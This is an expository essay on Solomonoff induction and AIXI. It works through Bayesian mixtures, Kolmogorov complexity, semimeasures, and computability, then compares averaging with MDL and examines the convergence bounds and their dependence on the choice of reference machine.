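# How Solomonoff induction and AIXI treat hypotheses, and the limits of their idealisations of intelligence

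## Background: predicting a sequence with a weighted sum of programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It takes every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted average. AIXI is a theory of action in which an agent uses the same average to pick the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer can carry out either procedure exactly, so their defenders offer them as ideals of prediction and intelligence that real systems can only approach. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses much the same mathematics but concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. The disagreement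 depends on what a hypothesis is and on what a machine can compute.

### Predicting one bit at a time

A predictor receives bits (0s and 1s) one at a time. Before each bit arrives, it must state the probability that the bit will be a 1, knowing only the bits so far. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this problem covers all of inductive inference, because any question about the unobserved, such as what the weather will do tomorrow or whether the next raven will be black, can be restated as a question about how a record continues. When the record is encoded in bits, the question is about the next few bits.

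Probabilities for single bits multiply up into probabilities for whole strings, and the theory mostly works with strings. Write $\mu(x)$ for the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string $x$. The function $\mu$ is a *measure* if it satisfies

$$\mu(\text{empty string}) = 1, \qquad \mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x).$$

The second condition holds because a sequence beginning with $x$ must continue with a 0 or a 1. For a fair coin, every string of length $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. Under a measure $\mu$, the probability that the next bit is 1 after seeing $x$ is $\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$.

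Now suppose that someone is tossing one of two biased coins. Coin A lands 1 with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4, and the predictor doesn't know which coin it is. Each coin defines a measure, and these two measures are the hypotheses. A *Bayesian mixture* starts with a positive weight for each hypothesis, here 1/2 and 1/2, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

$$\rho(x) = \tfrac12\,\mu_A(x) + \tfrac12\,\mu_B(x).$$

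An equivalent way to run the mixture is to update the weights as the bits come in. After each bit, multiply every hypothesis's weight by the probability that it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one. If the first three tosses are 1, 1 and 0, the weights move like this:

| Bits seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
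| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 11 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| 110 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

The mixture is itself a measure, but unlike a coin's, its probability for a 1 changes with the history. As A's weight grows, A's predictions count for more in the mixture, but this never amounts to selecting A as the coin.

The usual score for comparing predictors in this field is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm (base 2 here) of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and infinite for zero. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss on a string $x$ is $-\log_2 \rho(x)$. On the string 110, coin A's loss is about 2.83 bits, coin B's is about 4.42, and the mixture's is about 3.42.

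So the mixture did worse than the better coin by roughly 0.58 bits. It can never do worse by more than one bit, however long the tossing goes on, because the sum $\rho(x)$ includes the term $\tfrac12\mu_A(x)$. This makes $\rho(x)$ at least half of $\mu_A(x)$, and halving a probability adds one bit of loss. In general, a mixture gives every string at least $w$ times the probability that a hypothesis with weight $w$ gives it. This property is called *dominance*, and it caps the extra loss at $-\log_2 w$ bits. Sterkenburg points out that the cap holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the bits came from.

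That is a reason to include as many hypotheses in the mixture as possible. The mixture can include an infinite list of them if their weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Solomonoff used computer programs to supply both the list and the weights.

### Machines, programs and their lengths

The *Turing machine* is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Alan Turing introduced it in 1936 as an idealisation of a person calculating on paper. The version in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) has an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one internal state and one scanned symbol, and specifies the machine's next state and either what it writes or which way it moves. The machine halts when no rule applies, but some machines never halt on some inputs.

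Turing machines are simple, but they can compute everything that Python or any other general programming language can. Each machine has a finite list of rules, so one can number all the machines. A *universal* machine takes a machine's number and an input, and imitates that machine on that input. It is in effect an interpreter for a programming language, and the number and input together form a program.

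No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether any given program halts. If one could, we could use it to build a machine that, given the number $i$, runs forever if machine $i$ halts on its own number, and halts if machine $i$ does not. Given its own number, this new machine would halt if and only if it didn't, which is a contradiction. Most of the limits on Solomonoff induction result, directly or indirectly, from the fact that the halting problem can't be solved.

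The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, the *reference machine*, print $x$ and halt. A string of a million 0s has a very low complexity for its length. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages.

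$K$ is not computable. If it were, a short program could search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. However, one can approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The recorded length eventually reaches $K(x)$, but as Zvonkin and Levin remark in their 1970 survey *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, no step of the procedure shows whether this has already happened.

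Program lengths also give weights. If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs is at most one. This is called Kraft's inequality. Bédard illustrates it with the four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for which the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1$. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out a program, the chance of getting a particular program of length $n$ is $2^{-n}$. Two different programs can't both come up, so these chances sum to at most one. So $2^{-\text{length}}$ works as a weight even for infinitely many programs, and each extra bit of length halves it.

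### Streams in, streams out

A machine that halts with one finished answer is poorly suited to a sequence that keeps going, so prediction theory uses *monotone machines*. These read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits, without ever erasing any output. Zvonkin and Levin call this a "process" and define it by the condition that a longer input can only extend the output.

If the input to a monotone machine is a sequence of fair coin tosses, its output is random too, and each string $x$ has a definite probability of being the start of that output. A machine that copies its input gives the fair-coin measure. A machine that reads its input in pairs, writing 0 for the pair 00 and 1 for any other pair, gives the measure for coin A. Programs can therefore express hypotheses that involve chance as well as fixed patterns.

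Both of those machines write forever on almost every sequence of coin tosses, but a monotone machine need not. Suppose one reads a single bit, then writes nothing if the bit is 0 and copies the rest of the input if it is 1. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1/4 and with 1 with probability 1/4. These probabilities sum to only 1/2 because the machine writes nothing the other half of the time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use these same numbers as their simple example of the problem.

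A machine that may at some point never print again therefore satisfies only an inequality:

$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

A function $\nu$ of this kind is a *semimeasure*. The difference between the two sides of the second inequality is the probability that the output stops after $x$.

No algorithm can separate the programs that define measures from those that may stop producing output, although a list of only the former would be neater. For any Turing machine and any input, one can write a program that simulates the machine on that input, prints nothing during the simulation, and prints 0s forever once the simulation halts. This program defines a measure if and only if the simulated machine halts, so a reliable filter would solve the halting problem. A list of all the hypotheses that programs can express must therefore include those that do not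 define measures.

The meaning of the missing probability is less clear. Wyeth and Hutter say it can be read as a literal chance that the sequence ends, or as the hypothesis merely making no further predictions, which leaves the predictor ignorant. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match any real chance of an ending. Sterkenburg is more dismissive and treats semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity. If the universe could end, and bit sequences can encode anything, then the bits could encode the ending too. That seems a fair objection to the literal reading, though some probability is still missing.

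One repair is *normalisation*, which rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to one:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa) = \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)},$$

where $a$ is the next bit and the empty string gets probability 1. Suppose that a mixture gives weight 1/2 to "1s forever" and weight 1/2 to "a single 1, then silence". After a first 1, the mixture gives probability 1/2 to another 1, probability 0 to a 0, and has 1/2 missing. Normalisation turns the 1/2 into 1. The silent hypothesis drops out of the prediction and the remaining one takes over. The ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 0 stays as it was, so normalisation adds no opinion about which bit is likelier.

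### Three grades of computability

There are three grades of computability, and which one applies to these probabilities matters later. A function is *computable* if some program, given $x$ and a desired accuracy, outputs the function's value at $x$ to within that accuracy and halts. Coin A's measure is computable because a string of $n$ bits with $k$ ones has probability $3^k/4^n$.

A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce an endless series of estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. The program doesn't have to give a bound on the error of any estimate. For example, the function that is 1 if machine number $i$ halts on a blank tape and 0 if it doesn't is lower semicomputable. The program starts with the estimate 0, runs the machine, and switches to 1 if the machine halts. If the estimate is still 0 after a billion steps, the true value could still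 be 1, because the machine might halt later.

*Limit computable* is a weaker condition still. The estimates converge, but they may rise and fall on the way. For example, if we subtract the halting quantity for machine $j$ from the one for machine $i$, the estimate may rise when $i$ halts and fall when $j$ does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which we can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer, but we never know whether it has run long enough. They consider limit computability the least we should require of any theoretical ideal, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate anything beyond it.

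The semimeasures that monotone machines produce are in the middle grade, lower semicomputable. If we run a machine for $t$ steps on all inputs of up to $t$ bits, we can compute the share of coin-toss sequences that have already led to an output beginning with $x$. This share never decreases as $t$ grows. Zvonkin and Levin give Levin's proof of the converse, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure can be produced by a monotone machine fed with coin tosses.

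A prediction, however, is a quotient, $\nu(x1)/\nu(x)$, so a better estimate of the numerator raises it and a better estimate of the denominator lowers it. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture are only in the lowest of these grades, with or without normalisation.

### Where the theories came from

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed setting the starting probabilities of sequences by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them, and warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Over the next two years, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the closely related notion of complexity, Kolmogorov through an interest in information and Chaitin through randomness. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework in a 1970 survey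 with Zvonkin and a dissertation of January 1971, which Levin (2010) published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. Levin proved that one lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all the others, whereas no computable measure dominates all computable measures, and gave this as one reason for introducing the wider class. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter joined Solomonoff's theory to sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when the probabilities of their consequences are known, by replacing the known probabilities with a universal mixture. Hutter called the resulting agent AIξ (the name AIXI came later) and listed its uncomputability as its major drawback.

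## What counts as a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's construction sums over programs, while Levin's sums over semimeasures. The two yield the same family of predictors, but the first suggests that a hypothesis is a program and the second that it is a semimeasure.

### Adding up programs

Fix a universal monotone machine $U$ as the reference machine, and write $U(p)=x*$ if $U$, after reading the input $p$, has written an output that begins with $x$. A program $p$ is *minimal* for $x$ if this holds for $p$ but not for any shorter beginning of $p$. Solomonoff's predictor is

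$$M(x) = \sum_{\text{minimal } p:\; U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

Restricting the sum to minimal programs prevents double counting. A monotone machine never erases output, so if the input 10110 makes it print $x$, then 101100 and 101101 do too, but their probability is already included in that of 10110. No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another, so the sum is at most one. It equals the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$ when fair coin tosses supply the input.

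Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula by starting from indifference between programs. Suppose that some program of at most 10 bits generates the data, and that all 1,024 strings of 10 bits are equally likely. A 3-bit program that ignores whatever follows it has 128 extensions to 10 bits, so it gets 1/8 of the total probability. A 9-bit program has only two extensions and gets 1/512. Short programs get more weight here only because more strings begin with them.

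The formula allows for chance through the way some programs use their input, even though every program in the sum produces $x$ with certainty. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs, whose code and data fix the output, from samplers, which read their code and then read further bits to use as random numbers.

The machine for coin A in the previous section, which writes 0 for the input pair 00 and 1 for any other pair, is a sampler. Suppose its code on $U$ is $c$ bits long. To print 110, it needs the code, then one of three pairs, then again one of three pairs, then 00. That makes nine minimal programs of $c+6$ bits each, and together they contribute

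$$9 \cdot 2^{-(c+6)} = 2^{-c}\cdot\tfrac{9}{64}.$$

The fraction 9/64 is the probability of 110 under coin A, so the sampler adds to $M$ exactly what a hypothesis with weight $2^{-c}$ would add to a mixture. The hypothesis is the biased coin, and the nine programs are nine ways it could have produced the data.

### Adding up semimeasures

Levin's form starts with the hypotheses themselves. Take a list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, give each a positive weight, and define

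$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1.$$

The weights must be lower semicomputable too. This makes $\xi$ lower semicomputable, and therefore a member of the class it averages over. A common choice of weights is $w_i = 2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $i$.

A list of semimeasures made by enumerating all the machines contains repeats, because different machines can produce the same semimeasure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accounts for this by defining the weight of a hypothesis as the sum of the weights of all its appearances in the list.

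### How the two forms are related

Every program for $U$ consists of the code for some machine $T_i$ followed by an input for that machine. Grouping the programs in $M$ by machine gives

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\text{length of the code for } T_i}\;\lambda_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed with coin tosses, produces an output beginning with $x$. This is the coin A calculation for all machines at once. The functions $\lambda_i$ include every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so $M$ is a universal mixture.

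Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, also proved the converse. Given any universal mixture, they construct a universal machine whose $M$ equals it. They split each weight into powers of 1/2 and give the machine codewords of matching lengths. For example, a hypothesis with weight 5/8 gets one codeword of 1 bit and one of 3 bits, since 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. They assumed without proof that the constructed machine can imitate every other machine. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, found this gap and showed how to close it.

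The theorem is about classes. The set of all functions $M$, one for each universal machine, is the same as the set of all functions $\xi$, one for each permitted choice of weights. (Wood and colleagues leave out the empty string, to which $M$ gives probability 1 and $\xi$ slightly less.)

An older and weaker result is that a single machine's $M$ is equal, up to a constant factor, to the $\xi$ whose weights are $2^{-K}$ on the same machine, meaning that each dominates the other. They are still different functions and can make different predictions. Suppose that each always gives a string at least half the probability that the other gives it. Then $\xi$ could give 0.005 to both $x0$ and $x1$, while $M$ gives them 0.0025 and 0.01. If neither leaves any probability for stopping after $x$, then $\xi$ predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 and $M$ predicts it with probability 4/5, even though their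 total log losses stay within one bit of each other. By the theorem about classes, this $M$ is exactly equal to some other $\xi$, with weights that come from the lengths of the machine codes.

The equivalence also bears on the common view that Solomonoff induction works by favouring simplicity. Sterkenburg proved that the definition of $M$ doesn't need a fair coin. If tosses of coin A supply the input, the universal machines as a group yield the same class of predictors. But under coin A the input 111 has probability 27/64 and the input 0 has probability 1/4, so a longer program can outweigh a shorter one. Sterkenburg infers that the preference for short programs is an artefact of one way of writing the predictors down. Hutter had argued that the weights $2^{-K}$ are optimal because they dominate all other permitted weights. Sterkenburg replies that every universal mixture can be rewritten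 with weights that have this property, so the property doesn't single out any particular mixture.

That rewriting is possible because the same predictor can be divided into hypotheses in more than one way. A mixture of universal mixtures, for example, is itself a universal mixture, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out. A weaker form of the simplicity claim still holds. Since the weights sum to at most 1, all but at most a thousand hypotheses must have a weight below 1/1000.

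Dominance alone does not make a semimeasure a universal mixture. For any program that prints a long output, there is another that runs it until $n$ bits have appeared and then stops. Wood and colleagues use this to show that every $M$ assigns some probability to the output ending at each length. It is easy to define a dominant semimeasure that assigns no probability to the output ending before the first bit, and this semimeasure is not the $M$ of any machine. Wood and colleagues note that the proof of convergence requires only dominance, and leave open whether the extra properties of $M$ are useful.

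### What a hypothesis must provide

In both forms, a hypothesis is a function that assigns a probability to every finite string, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a coin. "It lands heads 70% of the time" is a complete hypothesis, which for example gives two heads followed by a tail the probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. "It lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" is only a partial hypothesis, because it is consistent with many distributions and so leaves the probability of the same three tosses undefined. "All ravens are black" is partial for the same reason.

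The requirement that a hypothesis predict all the data is severe if the data are everything that someone observes. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the user gjm points out that a program that perfectly explained all our observations would need a complete theory of physics, because we read scientific papers, and at least as much intelligence as any person we meet. The proposals that people compare in practice explain only some of their experience. A hypothesis in the mixture can treat the rest as coin tosses, since that is still a prediction, but the mixture excludes any rule that makes no prediction about the rest.

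A hypothesis is also fixed, and only its weight changes as data come in. It can describe a changing world, or a process that learns from its own past, but it must include the rule for the change or learning from the beginning. When a scientist amends a theory after a surprising result, the amended theory counts as a different hypothesis, which had its own weight all along. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as an advantage because it settles how much to believe a theory that someone invents after seeing the evidence. The theory gets the weight $2^{-K}$ regardless of when someone thought of it. If it fits the data only by containing a copy of them, it must be at least about as complex as the data, so its weight is correspondingly small.

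Finally, all hypotheses share a single total weight. Rathmanner and Hutter require them to be mutually exclusive, with exactly one of them true. When one hypothesis gains weight, the others together lose the same amount, even if two hypotheses succeed on quite different parts of the data.

### A worked example with three programs

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and there are only three programs. The first, "repeat 01", is 5 bits long. The second is a fair-coin sampler with 3 bits of code, which copies one input bit for each bit of output. The third, "print 010101, then zeros", is 9 bits long.

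| Program | Starting weight | Probability of 010101 | Product | Weight after the data | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 01 | 1/32 | 1 | 16/512 | 16/18 | 1 |
| fair-coin sampler | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| 010101, then zeros | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 1/18 | 1 |

The products add up to 18/512, and dividing each by this total gives the weights after the data. The mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 is

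$$\tfrac{16}{18}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{18}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{18}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{35}{36} \approx 0.972.$$

The product in the sampler's row is 1/512 in both forms of the theory. In $\xi$, it is a weight of 1/8 times a probability of 1/64. In $M$, it is $2^{-9}$, the weight of a single minimal program made up of 3 bits of code and the six bits 010101, which the code copies.

The sampler starts with the largest weight because its code is the shortest, but each new bit of data halves its product. After two bits its product equals that of "repeat 01", and after six it is sixteen times smaller. "Print 010101, then zeros" fits the data as well as "repeat 01" does, so the ratio between those two stays at its initial 16 to 1. They predict the same seventh bit and first differ at the eighth. If the seventh bit is 1, both drop to zero and the sampler has all the weight. In the full theory, infinitely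 many other programs would also remain, such as "print 010101, then ones".

### Averaging or choosing

A more familiar way to use hypotheses is to choose the best one and predict from it alone. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL) chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), describing a hypothesis $Q$ takes $K(Q)$ bits, and describing data $x$ using $Q$ takes a further $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits. If each hypothesis has weight $2^{-K(Q)}$, the one with the shortest total description also has the largest product of its weight and the probability it gives the data. MDL predicts using only that hypothesis's row of the table.

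In the example, the totals are 5 bits for "repeat 01" and 9 bits for each of the others, so MDL predicts a 0 with certainty. If a 1 comes, MDL's log loss is infinite, while the mixture's is about 5.2 bits. MDL's predictions also change more abruptly. After one bit of data it still selects the sampler and predicts 1/2, and after three bits it selects "repeat 01" and predicts the next bit with certainty. The mixture's probability for the correct next bit rises gradually, from 0.60 before any data to 0.97 after six bits.

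Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call this procedure static MDL. They also study a dynamic version, which looks for the best description of each possible continuation separately. In the dynamic version, 0101010 takes 5 bits and 0101011 takes 10, so a 0 is 32 times as likely as a 1. After normalisation, the probability of a 0 is 32/33, or 0.970, very close to the mixture's figure. Poland and Hutter proved that both versions converge to the true probabilities if the true source is among the hypotheses. However, their bounds on the total error are exponentially worse than the mixture's, and the bounds are sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. They add that static MDL is used throughout machine learning. Training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with that network, is roughly static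 MDL.

One can also select among programs without first grouping them into hypotheses. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter 2005) examines a predictor that replaces $M(x)$ with its largest term, $2^{-Km(x)}$, where $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter say that this term dominates the sum, and in the example it makes up 16 parts of 18. But coin A's contribution to the probability of 110 came in nine equal parts, and for a string with a hundred 1s there would be $3^{100}$ of them. Other programs can encode such a string in fewer bits, so $Km(x)$ is usually close to $-\log_2 M(x)$. Sterkenburg notes, however, that no constant bounds the difference between the two.

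Hutter found that closeness of this kind is not enough for good prediction, because predictions depend on ratios. On a computable sequence without noise, the predictions from shortest programs converge to the right ones. On noisy data they can fail with positive probability, while $M$'s predictions converge. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* had attributed the risk of failure to sequences that are untypical of their source. Such sequences have probability zero, so they can't account for all the failures Hutter found. Hutter does not suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice, and thinks minor extra assumptions might be enough to prove that it performs well.

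## The prediction guarantee and its dependence on the programming language

The proof that the full mixture's predictions converge starts from dominance, the property that kept the two-coin mixture within one bit of the better coin.

### From dominance to a bound on log loss

Take a universal mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x)$ and any one of its hypotheses, $\nu_i$. If we drop every other term from the sum, what remains can't be larger than the sum was:

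$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

This is dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The first two terms are the total log losses of the mixture and of the hypothesis. If the weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the hypothesis, the last term is $K$ bits. So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most $K$ bits, on strings of any length.

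Over a million bits, the mixture's extra loss relative to a hypothesis with $K = 100$ averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. Because this bound holds whatever the source of the data, Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, suggests treating the hypotheses as competing forecasters and the mixture as a pool of their forecasts. This interpretation doesn't require assuming that any of the forecasters describes how the data arise.

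However, the bound compares the mixture only with its own members. Suppose that a mixture of coin A and coin B, which land 1 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, has to predict the sequence 010101…. Each coin loses about 2.42 bits on every pair 01, and so does the mixture. The mixture stays within one bit of the better coin, as the bound guarantees, but assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol would lose only 2 bits per pair. A universal mixture avoids this problem because "repeat 01" is one of its hypotheses, and its guarantee is strong only because its class of hypotheses is so large.

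### Counting errors on a computable sequence

Suppose some program prints the sequence, and the corresponding hypothesis has complexity $K$. That hypothesis gives probability 1 to every initial part of the sequence, so its log loss is zero. The mixture's total log loss on the infinite sequence is then at most $K$ bits.

To turn this into a bound on errors, let $p_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives to the bit that actually comes at step $t$, and count $1-p_t$ as the error. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, $1-p \le \ln(1/p)$, and $\ln(1/p)$ is $\ln 2$ times $\log_2(1/p)$. Adding up over all steps gives

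$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p_t) \;\le\; \ln 2\,\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\log_2\frac{1}{p_t} \;\le\; K\ln 2.$$

For $K=100$ the bound is about 69. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound in this form, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) add a constant in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. They do so because they allow any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, and its weights need not be exactly $2^{-K}$.

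These errors are fractional, so a prediction of 0.9 for the right bit counts as a tenth of an error. If the predictor has to name a bit and always names the more likely one, a similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Each wrong guess means the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. Log loss over the whole sequence is at most $K$ bits, so the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

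The bound can be fairly tight. In the three-program example of the previous section, "repeat 01" has 16/81 of the total starting weight, which gives a bound of $\ln(81/16)$, or about 1.62. If the sequence alternates forever, the mixture's errors add up to about 1.39.

### Random sources

If the source is random, even someone who knows its exact probabilities will often mispredict the next bit. A useful bound must therefore limit the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

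Let the source be a computable measure $\mu$ of complexity $K$. If we average the log-loss inequality over sequences drawn from $\mu$, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of $\mu$ itself by at most $K$ bits, or $K\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. Write $m_t$ for the mixture's probability that bit $t$ is a 1, and $q_t$ for the true probability, both given the bits before it. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra loss at step $t$, in natural logarithms, is at least $2(m_t-q_t)^2$. Together these give

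$$\mathbb{E}\,\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(m_t-q_t)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,K\ln 2.$$

Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. For $K=100$, its right side is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions can be off by that much or more. Since the expected sum is finite, the differences shrink to zero with probability 1.

A constant bound on the total error over an infinite future is unusual in statistics. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds it less surprising because one can list all the computable sources. Convergence theorems normally deal with families too large to list, such as coins with every possible real-valued bias, and no weighting can give every member a positive weight.

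### What the bounds leave open

None of these results gives a step after which errors stop. A total error of 69 can occur early or late, and a short program can print 0s for an astronomically long time before it switches to 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter quote a result that, on a computable sequence, the error at step $n$ is at least $2^{-K(n)}$ and at most a constant times that, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. The error therefore jumps whenever $n$ has a short description. After 1,000,000 ones in a row, the mixture gives a higher probability to a 0 than it does after 982,093 ones, because "print a million 1s, then a 0" is the shorter program. The three-program mixture's error also jumps, from 0.028 at the seventh bit to 0.071 at the eighth, where "010101, then zeros" first disagrees with "repeat 01".

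Rathmanner and Hutter reply that these jumps are tiny in absolute terms and that the total bound limits them. They add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the jumps. This second argument doesn't apply to a machine that records every bit. Since $K$ is uncomputable, the user generally can't calculate the total bound.

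The bounds also don't guarantee that the mixture identifies the true hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis might be a fair coin, and another a source that makes one fair toss, then prints 1s forever if the toss gave a 1 or continues with fair tosses if it gave a 0. If the first bit is a 0, both hypotheses make the same correct predictions from then on, whichever one is true, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. This is a counterexample to Solomonoff's 1964 speculation that on very long strings almost all the weight would go to a single best predictor.

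Convergence to the truth depends on realisability. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg doubts that we can evaluate such a claim about nature, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Without the assumption, the mixture can fail completely. For example, no program prints the sequence in which each bit is the one to which the mixture assigns the lower probability, and the mixture's error on this sequence is at least 1/2 at every step. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction against computable predictors. The log-loss bound still holds, but only because every hypothesis in the class does nearly as badly.

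### The constant and the machine

The bounds all contain $K$, which depends on the reference machine, though only up to a constant. This is the *invariance theorem*, and it has a counterpart for $M$. For any two universal monotone machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$M_U(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-c}\,M_V(x).$$

The proof uses the universality of $U$, which means that some string of $c$ bits makes $U$ behave exactly like $V$ on the input that follows. Putting that string in front of any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output. Every term in the sum for $M_V(x)$ therefore appears in the sum for $M_U(x)$, multiplied by $2^{-c}$. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, usually with a different constant.

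Because of such inequalities, it is standard to pick an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it, as *Law without law* (2017) does. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a hypothesis has a complexity of 100 bits on $U$, and imitating $U$ on $V$ takes 10,000 bits of overhead. The error bound is then $100 \times \ln 2$, or about 69, with $U$ as the reference machine, and $10{,}100 \times \ln 2$, or about 7,000, with $V$.

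The actual number of errors can be large too, not just the bound. Let $V$ be a machine that reads 10,000 bits of input. If they are all 0s, $V$ runs $U$ on the rest of the input. Otherwise it outputs its whole input unchanged. $V$ is universal because it can do anything that $U$ can do. But when we feed it coin tosses, it runs $U$ with probability only $2^{-10{,}000}$, and otherwise its output is just the coin tosses. On the sequence 010101…, the mixture based on $V$ gives the next bit a probability of about 1/2 until the data have halved the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis about 10,000 times. By then it has made about 5,000 errors. Ten thousand bits is 1,250 bytes, or roughly two hundred words of plain text, so an overhead of this size isn't outlandish for translating one programming language into another.

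### How far two universal mixtures can disagree

The probabilities that two machines give the same string can differ by as large a factor as we like. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string $s$ of a million coin tosses and an ordinary-looking machine $U$. $U$ almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so it gives $s$ a probability of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a second machine that prints $s$ if its input is 0, and runs $U$ on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. This machine gives $s$ a probability above 1/2. Müller's machines halt with a finished output, but the same construction works for monotone machines.

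The second machine can simulate $U$ with one extra bit of program, so its mixture is never more than one bit worse than $U$'s on any data. Its extreme bias toward $s$ therefore barely worsens its predictions of other data, and a long record of good predictions on such data would do little to show which of the two machines a predictor had started from.

The effect of changing machines depends on whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the constant's contribution per bit shrinks to zero, so the complexities per bit converge, as Sterkenburg notes. But if we fix the string first, we can make the ratio between the two machines' probabilities whatever we like by choosing suitable machines. Someone predicting what comes next from a particular set of data is in the second situation.

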